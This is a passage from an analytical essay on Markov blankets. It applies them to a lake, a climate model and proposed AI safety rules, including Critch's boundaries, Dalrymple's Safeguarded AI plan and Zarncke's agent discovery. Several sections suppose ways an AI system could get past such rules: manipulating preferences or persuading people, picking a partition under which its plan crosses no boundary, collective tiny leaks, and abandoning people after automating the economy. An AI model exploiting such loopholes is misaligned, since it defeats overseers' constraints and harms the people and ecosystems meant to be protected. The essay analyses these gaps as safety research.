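If *c* = 0.01, an invented value, today's total biomass raises the absorbed share by one percentage point. *S*₀/4 is 342.5 watts per square metre, so one unit of biomass adds about 3.4 watts per square metre. Biomass in the simulation fluctuates by about 0.03, which would change absorbed radiation by about 0.1 watts per square metre, nearly as much as temperature does in the original model.

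The inside and the outside would be almost perfectly dependent even given the blanket's whole history. Because of the simulation's time step, radiation at each moment equals a function of the previous temperature and biomass, plus noise of about 0.0003. An observer with the temperature record could subtract temperature's contribution to the radiation and calculate the biomass to within 0.0003 / 3.4, or about 0.0001 of today's total.

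A modeller could repair the partition by the same method that produced the external state, giving the living part of the albedo its own variable, with a short delay and some noise, and calling it active. Biomass then changes this variable, and the variable changes radiation, both of which the theory permits. But the new variable is nearly a copy of the biomass, so it unsurprisingly screens the biomass off. If the delay is short enough, the model also behaves almost exactly as it did before the repair. Whether the partition is valid then depends on a delay that nobody could measure and that no known process requires, because a forest absorbs more light as soon as it darkens.

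### Three claims about partitions

Every group of variables in one of Pearl's networks has a blanket, so any partition will do under his definition, but this isn't true of partitions into four kinds of state. In the 2026 model, 22 of the 24 assignments fail, and all 24 fail once life affects albedo directly. The influences between variables rule out most divisions, so a modeller can't simply put the blanket wherever they like.

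Calling one partition privileged requires something that distinguishes it from the others that work. For a cell, the membrane is a good candidate, because the cell makes it and biologists can locate it without statistics. Nobody has produced an equivalent for an ecosystem or the Earth. Rubin and his co-authors changed the role of albedo between 2020 and 2026 without showing that the earlier assignment was wrong, and the mirror image of their newer partition satisfies its equations just as well. In Pearson's simulated chemistry, even compact spots that visibly persist and divide were screened no better than empty disks.

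The evidence supports the remaining position, that several partitions are legitimate for different purposes. A researcher who studies how weathering and burial control carbon dioxide can reasonably treat albedo as set by ice. One who studies algae and clouds can't, because she wants to explain how life affects albedo. Each researcher chooses variables to suit her purpose, but the influences among those variables determine which partitions are valid, and she can be wrong about them.

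On this view, Bruineberg and colleagues are mostly right, at least about planets and ecosystems. That conclusion could still change for particular ecosystems. If researchers who started from different variables, for different purposes, kept finding the same boundary, and if it screened off inside from outside better than lines drawn at random, the simplest explanation would be that the boundary existed before anyone looked for it.

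## Proposals to define AI safety limits with Markov blankets

Since 2022, a small group of AI safety researchers has tried to use Markov blankets in rules that powerful AI systems would have to obey, mainly to protect people. Their boundary-based constraints would forbid an AI system from influencing what lies inside a protected boundary except through that boundary's normal channels, as speech reaches the brain through the ears. The placement of the blanket matters more in such a rule than in ecology, where two researchers can draw a lake's blanket in different places and both continue their work.

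### Why boundaries instead of preferences

Because people's preferences can change, it might be easier for a capable AI system that tries to satisfy them to change what people want than to provide it. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch lists the changeability of preferences among eight problems that he thinks a better notion of a boundary would help with. The others include confining an AI system to a "box" and building one that lets people correct it.

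One can respect a boundary without knowing what the system inside it wants. For example, Chris Lakin, who has written most of the introductions to this work, says one respects a bacterium by leaving its membrane intact. Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) collects posts by Critch and others, and quotes Critch's aim of treating boundaries as "more fundamental than preferences".

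Critch also thinks that boundaries are easier to agree on, because causation and mutual information mean the same thing to everyone. Two parties who want different things could therefore still agree on whether one of them had crossed a boundary. He speculates that colonies of living systems tend to develop shared rules for respecting boundaries for this reason. However, parties can agree on the formula for mutual information and still apply it to different variables, as Rubin and his co-authors did when they moved albedo from one role to another. This is less of a worry for human bodies, whose skin marks a clear boundary, than for nations, whose borders are often disputed.

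David Dalrymple, who writes as "davidad", has a more practical reason. A computer can check a plan only against a rule that somebody has written down exactly, and he hopes that "do not violate people's boundaries" is easier to write down than everything people value. In *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), he describes how to get useful work out of a system that is too powerful to trust:

1. People write a formal model of the relevant parts of the world and a specification of what a plan must achieve and avoid. AI systems no smarter than humans help them.
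2. The powerful system stays inside an isolated computer and searches for a plan to carry out one limited task in a limited time.
3. The system supplies a mathematical proof that the plan probably meets the specification. Dalrymple would cap the target at a probability such as 98%, because a system that keeps pushing towards certainty has a reason to gain more power.
4. A separate program, itself formally verified, checks the proof. The plan leaves the box only if the proof is sound.

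The specification would ban violating the "natural boundaries" of humans, so the powerful system would never need to care about people for their own sake. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), an early draft of the plan, Dalrymple called the underlying assumption the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. It holds that there is a set of features, simple enough for people to understand, such that humanity is very likely to survive if those features are almost entirely absent. According to an explanation of the plan that Lakin quotes, the ban would cover deaths from violence and pandemics but probably not deaths from cancer, which develops inside the patient's own blanket.

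Dalrymple has since replaced the draft with a programme called Safeguarded AI. In early 2024 it had about £50 million from the British government for three years. One reader doubted that anyone could check plans against a model as large as the real world. Dalrymple answered that the bounds on a plan's risk could be sound without being tight. If they were too loose to justify confidence, the plan would not be used, which would be a failure but not a catastrophe.

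### Critch's definition

Critch uses the definition to describe a living system as a part of the world with an inner part, the viscera, and a boundary that approximately separates the viscera from everything else. The boundary has an active part, which carries influence outwards, and a passive part, which carries it inwards. The viscera and the boundary together make decisions that keep all these conditions true.

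*W* is the complete state of the world at each moment, and its future depends on its past only through its present. A one-to-one map divides *W* into four parts: the viscera *V*, the active boundary *A*, the passive boundary *P* and the environment *E*. These correspond to internal, active, sensory and external states, respectively. Because the map is one-to-one, it leaves nothing out and counts nothing twice. The four parts need not be regions of space.

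Two quantities measure how far the boundary falls short of perfect separation:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Infiltration} &= \operatorname*{Agg}_{t}\; I\big[(V_{t+1}, A_{t+1});\, E_t \mid V_t, A_t, P_t\big] \\
\text{Exfiltration} &= \operatorname*{Agg}_{t}\; I\big[(P_{t+1}, E_{t+1});\, V_t \mid A_t, P_t, E_t\big]
\end{aligned}
$$

*I* is conditional mutual information, and Agg combines its values across all time steps, for instance by taking their average or maximum. Infiltration is how much the present environment improves a prediction of what a person will think and do next, when the person's present thoughts, actions and perceptions are already known. A virus that gets in unnoticed can cause it. Exfiltration is how much the person's present thoughts (the viscera) improve a prediction of the next environment and perceptions, when the present environment, actions and perceptions are already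 known. A machine that read a person's thoughts directly from the brain would cause it.

A decision rule represents the system's decisions. It takes the present viscera and boundary and gives probabilities for the next viscera and actions. Because the rule ignores the environment, it can describe the system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. A system survives, in Critch's sense, as long as some such rule keeps describing it well, which depends on both the system's own choices and a hospitable environment.

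Crossing a boundary does not violate it if the crossing follows the decision rule. Critch imagines two single-celled paramecia, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. If Alex lets Bailey's decision rule determine whether Bailey's membrane opens, Alex can cross Bailey's boundary without violating it.

Any function of the right form counts as a "decision" rule here. A pendulum on a beam follows a rule that depends only on its own motion and the beam's, and following it does not end the arrangement. The pendulum seems to qualify as a living system, so Critch may face the same problem with pendulums that Kirchhoff and colleagues did.

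### How Critch differs from Friston

With independent noise and short time steps, infiltration and exfiltration are zero when the influences that sparse coupling forbids are absent. Critch's diagram is therefore nearly the same as Friston's. He noticed this when he came across a 2022 textbook on active inference by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston, and found the resemblance encouraging.

Critch's definition avoids the dispute over whether sparse coupling produces a blanket. In the earlier example, the river's present level did not screen the marsh from the pond, because both still reflected last week's flood. Critch's formulas also condition on the marsh's own present level. Once an observer knows the present levels of the marsh and the river, the pond's level doesn't help predict the marsh's level a moment later, so the river is a perfect boundary. The definition also doesn't require a steady state.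 But it provides no synchronisation map, and so no reason to say that the marsh infers the pond. Critch doesn't need such a map, because he wants to know when one system intrudes on another.

He says he finds Friston's writings "somewhat inscrutable" about what counts as a decision, an inference or an action, and prefers to build on Pearl's causal diagrams. He also rejects the textbook's assumption that living systems minimise free energy. Many organisms, he argues, settle for what is good enough, and organisms that bargain with each other can save energy for other goals. He thinks organisms persist because they tend to keep themselves working as decision-makers, whether or not they minimise surprise. These objections are stronger against a claim about what organisms strive for than against Friston's weaker claim that one can always describe a system at steady state as if it were doing inference.

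### What a leak of 0.027 bits allows

No real boundary is perfect, so a usable rule has to tolerate some leakage. The leaky blanket in the first section left a partial correlation of 0.19 between inside and outside. To turn that into Critch's measure, let the outside variable be the environment now and the inside variable be the viscera one step later. For normally distributed variables the leak is then

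$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 - r^2\right) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 - 0.1925^2\right) \approx 0.027 \text{ bits per step}$$

This is a small fraction of one bit, the information gained by learning the result of a fair coin toss. *The problem of infinite information flow* (2025) measures influence between two processes with transfer entropy, a quantity of the same form, in bits per unit of time.

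It is tempting to treat 0.027 bits as negligible, but the number doesn't show how much harm the leak can do. Suppose that every day there is 1 chance in 365 that somebody poisons a man in a way that bypasses his boundary. The poison always kills him within the day, and nothing else could kill him. The leak is then the uncertainty about whether the poisoning happens:

$$\tfrac{1}{365}\log_2 365 + \tfrac{364}{365}\log_2\tfrac{365}{364} \approx 0.027 \text{ bits per day}$$

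A limit loose enough to permit the faint statistical leak would also permit an attack that kills the man within about a year on average. Limiting the maximum leak over time instead of the average makes no difference, because the leak is the same every day he is alive.

The number also depends on how predictable the inside is. In the leaky example, random noise affects the inside variable about five times as strongly as the leak does. If the noise were ten times weaker, the same influence would leak about 1.1 bits. With no noise, an exact measurement of the inside would reveal the outside exactly, so the leak would be infinite however weak the influence was.

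Critch suggests two ways to measure how badly a decision rule describes a system. The Kullback–Leibler divergence has the same weakness as the leak in bits. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the outcomes have moved, so it could count a death as worse than a sneeze. But somebody would have to decide how far apart the states of a living and a dead person are, compared with those of a healthy and a sneezing one, and the boundary was supposed to make such judgements about what matters unnecessary.

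Critch doesn't think the length of the time step is crucial, but it can change what counts as infiltration. Suppose a woman reads a letter at nine in the morning. With one-second steps, the letter affects her eyes first and her thoughts later, so nothing bypasses the boundary. With one-day steps that run from midnight to midnight, the letter is in a postbag at the first midnight and her eyes show no trace of it, but by the next she knows what it says, so ordinary reading counts as infiltration.

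Very short time steps cause the opposite problem. A knife has to pass through the skin before it reaches anything underneath, so at each instant the state of the skin accounts for what happens below it next, and a stabbing involves almost no infiltration. A rule based only on infiltration would therefore not rule out the stabbing. Critch's definition can still count it as a violation, because the victim's decision rule soon stops describing the victim.

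### What would count as a violation

Lakin's *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023) proposes such a rule, equating boundary violations with infiltration across human Markov blankets. Dalrymple set out a different test when a reader questioned Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* (2024), and applied it to the reader's cases. The test starts with an abstract model of a person that includes a boundary. An action pierces the boundary if it makes that model predict worse than the best model that has the same variables but allows influences to cross anywhere.

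| What somebody does | Is it a violation? | Dalrymple's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Distracts a person by speaking | Probably not | Speech uses the ordinary flow of information through the senses |
| Withholds a cure from a dying person | No | Failing to help has no effect compared with doing nothing |
| Destroys all of a person's food sources | Almost surely not | The plan needs separate goals, such as supplying food |
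| Encloses an occupied house in concrete | Probably | The model expects people to be able to walk to nearby streets |
| Offers a bad trade to someone swayed by another person's advertisement | No | The one making the offer did not corrupt the buyer's tendencies |
| Shows the advertisement | Perhaps | It depends on whether the advertisement resembles ordinary human influence |

The two tests give different results for the concrete house. The occupant can see the concrete and feel the locked door, so everything that affects her thoughts may reach her through her senses, and infiltration could be zero. Dalrymple's test counts the house as a violation because it compares her with a model of how people normally live. He accepts the odd consequence that if she was already a prisoner, more concrete would add no prediction error and would not count as a further violation.

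Persuasion is a harder problem for both. A manipulative message from an AI system enters through the eyes and ears like any other, so it need not involve any leakage. Dalrymple calls this a weak point of the concept, because advertising that people already accept is "already pretty bad". He suggests barring autonomous superhuman systems from sending messages to people, or adding a separate criterion for deception. Either would add a rule about content or communication to the boundary.

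Consent is another complication. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), a dialogue with Lakin, Dalrymple gives the example of a patient who agrees to let a surgeon cut out a tumour. A system that protected boundaries too strictly would prevent the operation. He would like to adopt what he calls Critch's "boundary protocols", under which people could agree to open their own boundaries, but says he doesn't see how to work out the mathematics. He also considers it inadequate for the definition to use a single clock for the whole world, and would prefer to order events by which can cause which.

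Other readers looked for harms that leave the victim's boundary intact. One imagined an attacker who knows Steve well enough to create minds he would care about, and then hurts them without telling him. Nothing inside Steve changes, so no test based on what happens inside him can detect the harm. The reader added that people could patch the loopholes they thought of, but a smarter system would find others. Dalrymple's proposal is less vulnerable to this, because the powerful system has to prove that its plan meets the specification and cannot simply look for gaps while it acts. But the proof covers only what the specification mentions, and a specification based on Steve's boundary would leave out the minds he cares about.

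### Agents that move

In *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023), the AI safety researcher Abram Demski argued that a Markov blanket cannot serve as the boundary of anything that moves in response to its surroundings. He credits the argument to Sam Eisenstat. Suppose the variables describe what is at each place at each time. An animal that sits still, or moves along a path known in advance, has a blanket made of the places around it. But if a grasshopper may jump left or right depending on a noise, no fixed set of places surrounds it in both cases without also enclosing other things.

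Demski wrote that watching which way the grasshopper jumps doesn't help, because a Markov blanket is defined by the probabilities before anyone learns the outcome. A modeller could instead give the grasshopper its own variable that follows it wherever it goes, but that requires already having identified the grasshopper, which is what the blanket was meant to do.

John Wentworth, another researcher in the field, replied that Demski's definition was too narrow because it assumed that a blanket must be a set of points in a causal diagram. Wentworth allows any variable that makes one group of variables independent of another, including one calculated from the physical state of the world. The temperature of an animal's skin would qualify, even though the skin keeps moving. Demski agreed that his assumption was unnecessary and marked the post as no longer endorsed. Its title now says that the claim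 holds unless the blankets are "non-causal".

Wentworth conceded that the simplest version still lacks some account of where the agent is. Demski still worried about causation, because Critch's boundary needs an input side and an output side, and if the blanket's variables don't come from a causal diagram, it is hard to say which way influence runs. Two fair coins show how probabilities can leave causation undetermined. They can be described by the first coin and the second coin, or by the first coin and whether the coins match. Both descriptions are complete, and in both the two variables are independent, so probabilities alone can't distinguish them. But turning over the first coin by hand changes only one variable in the first description and both in the second.

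Beck and Ramstead's flame-tracking algorithm handles movement, but it assumes a blanket from the start, so it doesn't answer Demski's question about causation. Demski has also said he would like a mathematical definition of *trying* not to violate another agent's boundary. None of the formulas above provides one, because they measure what crossed the boundary, not intent.

### Finding boundaries in data

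An AI system must be able to locate boundaries to respect them. In Dalrymple's plan, people would help build the model that contains them, so they could mark the boundaries themselves. Lakin suggests that a system could find the boundaries by working out what causes what in the world. Since 2025, two researchers have approached the problem with Markov blankets that hold only approximately.

Possati (2025), in *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*, gives every point in space a number between 0 and 1 that measures how close the inside and outside of a local blanket are to being independent, given the blanket. This describes boundaries that are only partly closed better than a yes-or-no test does, but a rule for an AI system would still need a cut-off.

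Zarncke's *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (December 2025) describes a program that looks for agents in unlabelled records of many variables over time. The program discards inactive variables and groups the rest by how much information they share. It then tests whether each group has a Markov blanket, allowing a leak of up to ε. If a test fails, the program tries again with fewer groups. Once the groups pass, it sorts their variables into sensory, active and internal states.

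The program made two notable kinds of error when Zarncke tried it on simulated agents with simple control rules. Agents quickly merged into one if they shared resources or otherwise interacted. The program also identified separate solar panels as one agent when they responded identically to the sun, which Zarncke found counterintuitive at first but came to accept.

The mergers are a serious problem for a safety rule. If the program treated a married couple as one agent, the rule would not cover harm that one spouse did to the other, because the harm would occur inside the boundary. Raising ε would help to separate the couple, but it would also permit more leakage from outside, and by the earlier arithmetic a tolerance of 0.027 bits a day would already allow a poisoning.

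Zarncke says the method does not yet find agents in real-world data. It needs many samples, and it can misplace a boundary if it misses a common cause. He worries particularly about AI systems built on language models, which may run on several computers and depend on human operators. But he thinks the method could work better on powerful AI systems than on people, because researchers may be able to see inside the AI systems.

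He left for later the more direct approach of intervening and watching what happens. DeepMind (2022) had already proposed a definition of this kind, in which agents are systems that adapt when the effects of their actions on the world change. An experiment could distinguish between the two descriptions of the coins and expose a weak boundary that looked sound only because nothing had tested it. But an AI system that looked for people's boundaries this way would have to experiment on the people it was supposed to leave alone.

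## Applying boundary-based AI safety limits to ecosystems

The boundary proposals are mainly about people, but their proponents allow for protecting other things. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Dalrymple agrees that he wants to protect the boundaries of humans first, "to some degree" those of plants and animals, and perhaps those of nations and institutions. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* quotes Critch's view that principles for respecting boundaries are simple enough to transfer "across species and scales of organization". Ecosystems are organized at a larger scale than individual organisms, so such principles could in principle protect them.

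*Agent membranes and causal distance* (Lakin, 2024) describes membranes as things that maintain themselves despite disturbance, a definition that might exclude most ecosystems. A beaver pond might qualify, because beavers repair the dam when it leaks. But the shape of the ground determines an ordinary lake's shoreline, and no living thing repairs the ridge around a catchment.

Critch, Dalrymple and Lakin don't work out what their rules would mean for a lake or a climate, so this section applies Critch's measure of infiltration, and in places Dalrymple's test, to the invented lake from the second section and to the 2026 climate model.

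### One lake, three sets of verdicts

Suppose an AI system in a distant data centre manages the farms' fertiliser and a gate on the lake's outlet. Critch's definition puts everything in the world into one of the four parts, so anything a partition doesn't list counts as external. The AI system is therefore external in all three partitions. It crosses a boundary if it changes an internal or active state without going through a sensory one.

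| What the AI system does | Shoreline | Catchment | Community of species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders extra fertiliser, which farmers spread | Allowed: the phosphorus comes in by the inlet | Allowed: the fertiliser comes in as a delivery | Allowed: the phosphorus comes in by the inlet |
| Runs the machines that spread fertiliser already in the barns | Allowed: the soil is external | Forbidden: the soil is internal | Allowed: the soil is external |
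| Opens the gate to lower the lake by 10 cm | Forbidden: the outlet flow is active | Forbidden: the outlet flow is active | Allowed: the outlet and the water level are external |
| Draws a floating mass of toxic algae off through the gate | Forbidden: the outlet flow is active | Forbidden: the outlet flow is active | Forbidden: the algae are internal |

These verdicts assume that no extra phosphorus seeps in with the groundwater and that a 10 cm drop is too small to affect the fish or the gulls' nests.

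Whether the AI system may spread stored fertiliser or lower the lake depends on which partition the rule uses. The other two actions get the same result under every partition, and both results seem wrong. The rule allows adding extra fertiliser, which can feed so much algae that the fish suffocate when the algae rot and use up the oxygen. It also forbids drawing off the toxic algae, even though this would help the fish.

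A commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* conjectures, without proof, that a rule that refers only to the membrane, and not to what is inside it, will usually either let an adversary damage the inside or be so strict that the rule itself causes damage. Both failures occur in the lake example.

A rule that also counted outward crossings would count against careful use of fertiliser. If the AI system tests the soil and orders only as much fertiliser as the crops need, an internal state of the catchment directly affects a sensory one, which counts as exfiltration. If it orders the same large amount every year without testing, there is no exfiltration. Lakin suggests that tracking exfiltration might be useful because it protects people's privacy, but that reason doesn't apply to soil.

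The same channel carries what the lake needs and what harms it. The commenters raise this problem for a cell, whose membrane lets in some viruses much as it lets in nutrients. One of them can't explain the difference between the two cases without referring to preferences. In the lake, even the substance is the same, because algae need some phosphorus and the harm depends on the dose. A lake has no preferences to consult, so unlike a person it can't say which substances to keep out, and it can't consent to a treatment as Dalrymple's surgical patient can.

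### Dimming the Sun and clearing forests

In the 2026 model by Rubin and colleagues, the external state is the sunlight left after reflection, temperature is the sensory state, carbon dioxide is the active state and biomass is the internal state. An AI system that put a sunshade in space would change the external state and affect biomass only through temperature. The Markov blanket permits that route, so the sunshade would not cross the boundary, however much light it blocked. Blocking 8% would cut the solar constant from 1,370 to about 1,260 watts per square metre. By the earlier calculation, the model's warm state disappears below about 1,290, so the planet would freeze.

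On the real Earth, a sunshade would also reduce photosynthesis directly, which would cross the boundary. The model leaves out this link, so an AI system that checked its plan against the model could correctly prove that the plan respects the boundary.

Under Dalrymple's test, the sunshade might still violate a boundary. He says a sound pierces a person's boundary if it goes beyond the "operating conditions" of the senses, and one could treat an extreme global temperature the same way. Somebody would then have to specify the acceptable range of temperatures, and the protection would come from that range.

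The model has no term for clearing forests or burning coal, so somebody has to add these activities, either inside or outside the biosphere, before using the model to judge an AI system that does them.

| What the AI system does | If it counts as external | If it counts as internal |
|---|---|---|
| Puts up a sunshade | Crosses nothing | Crosses outwards, because an internal state directly changes an external one |
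| Clears forests | Crosses inwards, because an external state directly changes biomass | Crosses nothing |
| Burns coal | Crosses inwards, because an external state directly changes carbon dioxide | Crosses nothing, because internal states may change active ones |

Every verdict reverses if the AI system is counted as internal rather than external. Machines aren't alive, which is a reason to count them as external. But Arthur and Wilkinson's definition of Gaia also covers the non-living processes that life interacts with, and a machine that people build and that cuts down trees would seem to qualify. If the rule treats only infiltration as a violation, as Lakin's does, an internal AI system could do all three things without breaking it.

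### Who picks the partition

Some researchers have proposed spraying sea salt into low clouds so that they reflect more sunlight. An external AI system that did this would cross the boundary in the 2020 partition, where albedo is an active state, but not in the 2026 partition, where albedo is part of the external state. A safety rule based on the boundary would therefore allow or forbid an AI system to change the climate this way depending on which partition it used.

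The people affected would therefore have reasons to argue over the partition. A fertiliser company would prefer a boundary at the shoreline to one around the catchment, because it would leave the fields outside. Under Dalrymple's plan, the people who build the world model would choose the partition. The powerful system's proof that its plan is safe can be valid even if they choose a bad one.

Letting the AI system find the partition itself would be worse, because several partitions can fit the same data equally well, as the two mirror-image partitions of the 2026 model do. A system pursuing a particular plan could choose a partition under which the plan crosses no boundary, without falsifying any measurements.

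For the lake, the choice between the shoreline and the catchment determines who controls the farms' soil, and none of the three partitions contains an obvious mistake. One commenter on Lakin's compilation thinks the differences between boundaries found with different theories are usually negligible, which may be true for many organisms but is not true for the lake.

### How much leakage to allow

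Ecosystems are open, so their boundaries leak even without an AI system. The shoreline's blanket omits the gulls' droppings, which left a correlation of 0.45 between the landfill's refuse and the phosphorus entering the lake. By the formula in the previous section, this is a leak of about 0.16 bits a year, six times the 0.027 bits of the earlier examples. The gulls' leak would already exceed a limit below 0.16 bits, and a higher limit would allow an AI system to cause a leak as large as theirs.

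Even if one counted only the leakage that the AI system adds, information would be a poor measure of it. Suppose the system pours exactly 500 kg of phosphorus into the lake from a boat every year, bypassing the inlet. This is more than eight times what the gulls bring, but the measured infiltration is zero because a quantity that never varies carries no information. If the system instead poured in a random amount that averaged 50 kg, the infiltration would be positive, although the harm would be much smaller.

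Dalrymple's test does better here because it compares what happens with what a model of the undisturbed lake predicts. That model is harder to build for a lake than for a person. Billions of people provide evidence about how a person normally behaves, but lakes differ in depth, climate and history, and farming has already changed most of them. A model of the Earth has the further problem that there is only one Earth to learn from.

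A limit on each AI system also does little to constrain the combined effect of many systems. In the discussion of Lakin's post, one commenter imagines a billion AI systems that each add a little toxic gas to the air, until the planet is uninhabitable. Suppose these small effects bypass a forest's boundary, vary independently and together account for half of the otherwise unexplained variation in the forest. The total leak is then 0.5 bits, but each system's share is less than a billionth of a bit. Every system would stay under a limit of 0.027 bits, but the forest would still be badly affected.

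The opposite approach is to make the boundary as tight as possible. Lakin describes agents as trying to "de-embed" themselves from their surroundings by minimising infiltration, and says he would like to be bulletproof himself. A lake gains much less from this. An AI system told to minimise infiltration across the shoreline could seal the lake bed with clay and put up nets to keep out the gulls. This would make the shoreline a better Markov blanket but cut the lake off from its springs and birds.

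### Four possible answers

Supporters of a boundary rule could respond to these problems in at least four ways. The table applies each response to the two actions for which the rule gave the wrong verdict under all three partitions of the lake.

| Response | Extra fertiliser that turns the lake green | Drawing off toxic algae |
|---|---|---|
| Protect only people | Allowed if people's water stays clean | Allowed |
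| Weight many boundaries | Allowed, whatever the weights | Ranked worst, whatever the weights |
| Fix one partition by public decision | Allowed under all three partitions | Forbidden unless the law makes an exception |
| Limit measured conditions | Forbidden | Allowed |

Dalrymple's plan comes close to protecting only people, though he has also described the aim as defending the boundaries of "existing sentient beings", which would include many animals but not a lake. The plan covers the environment through separate goals, such as clean water and a hospitable atmosphere. *Safety first* quotes his idea of specifying the absence of a catastrophe and adding a few limited tasks, such as supplying clean water, which would give humanity time to experiment at less risk.

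This avoids having to partition ecosystems, but it protects a lake only as far as people need it. An AI system could build a water treatment plant, meet its clean-water goal and let the lake fill with algae. People might also depend on something that nobody put on the list, such as the insects that pollinate crops. Protecting each wild animal individually would close part of this gap, but it could also prevent an AI system from culling deer that are eating a young forest.

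Some commenters on Lakin's post would give weight to many boundaries at once. One suggests an integral, in effect a weighted sum, over all possible membranes, including friendships, families and cities. Individual humans should end up with most of the weight. Such weighting could settle the disagreements between partitions. If the shoreline and the catchment had most of the weight, for example, lowering the lake would score badly, and the score for spreading stored fertiliser would depend on the catchment's share.

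However, weighting the boundaries cannot change the score of an action that crosses all of them or none of them. Ordering extra fertiliser crosses none of the lake's three boundaries, so it scores zero, while drawing off the toxic algae crosses all three and gets the highest possible score. If enough boundaries were added, the fertiliser order would eventually cross one, but the scores would then depend entirely on the weights, which somebody would have to choose. A commenter on the compilation thinks that resolving conflicts between so many partitions should guide ethical behaviour, but doubts that any single rule could capture the result.

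A public decision would at least make someone accountable for the partition. A commenter on Lakin's dialogue with Dalrymple says that culture or law has to choose some boundaries, such as those of property and municipalities, and that developers could build AI systems to respect boundaries the law already protects. European Union law set a precedent in 2000, when it began requiring member states to manage water by river basin, which is roughly the catchment partition.

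Letting a legislature choose the boundary gives up Critch's hope that boundaries are more fundamental than preferences, because the choice expresses preferences. The fertiliser company can also lobby the legislature. Choosing the catchment as the boundary doesn't make extra fertiliser a violation either, since the fertiliser comes in as a delivery. The European law sets the river basin as the unit of management, but it protects the water by separately requiring it to reach a good ecological and chemical condition.

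The fourth response is to limit conditions like these directly. Globaia's *Earth is the training distribution* proposes installing planetary boundaries as inviolable constraints on AI. It distinguishes hard constraints, which no plan may violate, from soft ones, which other aims can outweigh. Earth system scientists proposed the planetary boundaries in 2009 as limits for nine processes, including climate change and the use of fertiliser. "Boundary" here means a threshold that a measured quantity should not pass, rather than a divide between an inside and an outside.

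A cap on the lake's phosphorus concentration would forbid the extra fertiliser, however it reached the lake, but would allow the AI system to remove the algae. A permitted range for global temperature would forbid the sunshade. Neither limit would require deciding whether the AI system is inside or outside the biosphere.

Hard limits are difficult to apply when the world has already passed them. The proposed limit for carbon dioxide is 350 parts per million, and the air now contains more than 420. No plan could meet that limit by next year, so an AI system would have to do nothing unless people replaced the limit with a rule such as never raising the concentration further. That rule would need a way to divide responsibility among everyone who emits carbon dioxide. Limits also leave anything unmeasured unprotected, so an AI system required only to keep a lake clear could do so by poisoning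 it.

This is still the best of the four for ecosystems. Its thresholds are open to dispute, but ecologists can measure them, and it gives sensible results in cases where every partition fails. The drawback is that it no longer uses the Markov blanket. Dalrymple's plan already takes this approach for water and air, which suggests that he doesn't expect boundaries to protect the environment either.

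### Whether people are easier to protect

Choosing a partition for a person is much easier than choosing one for a lake. A surgeon, a police officer and a physiologist have different purposes, but they would usually all put the edge of the body at the skin. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* says it isn't clear how to specify the environment in advance, but that it should end up as roughly everything except the human. This works because people largely agree on what a human is. Three ecologists told to take everything except the lake would still arrive at the three partitions, because they disagree about what the lake includes.

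The skin isn't always the right boundary, though. Suppose a man with a poor memory keeps his plans on his phone, and an AI system secretly changes them. The changes reach him only through his eyes, so nothing crosses his skin improperly. But if the phone counts as part of his mind, as Clark's view would allow, the system has altered an internal state directly. Whether the system has violated his boundary therefore also depends on the partition. However, a person has far fewer plausible partitions than a lake, and a law could list phones and pacemakers as protected.

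Nave emphasises that living things constantly rebuild their boundaries. This matters less for a safety rule about people than for a theory of life, because new skin grows where the old skin was. But a lake that dries up in summer, or a forest that moves uphill as the climate warms, would need a new partition.

Some human cases remain unsettled. The commenter who favours legal boundaries asks when a fetus gets a boundary, whether euthanasia always violates one, and how much of a toxin a person may give someone else before it counts as a violation. People routinely expose others to toxins, for example by breathing out carbon dioxide near them or serving them alcohol. The toxin question is the same as the one about phosphorus in the lake, and treating the skin as the boundary doesn't help to answer it.

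People, like ecosystems, can also be harmed without anything crossing their boundaries. The commenter who thinks that boundaries rarely differ much between theories also imagines an AI system that automates the entire economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops maintaining the machines that keep them alive. Dalrymple says that failing to help is not a violation, so his test might not count this as one. A reply suggests that if the AI system had promised to support people, breaking the promise could count as theft. That would add a rule about promises, and it would protect people only if they had obtained the promise before they came to depend on the system.
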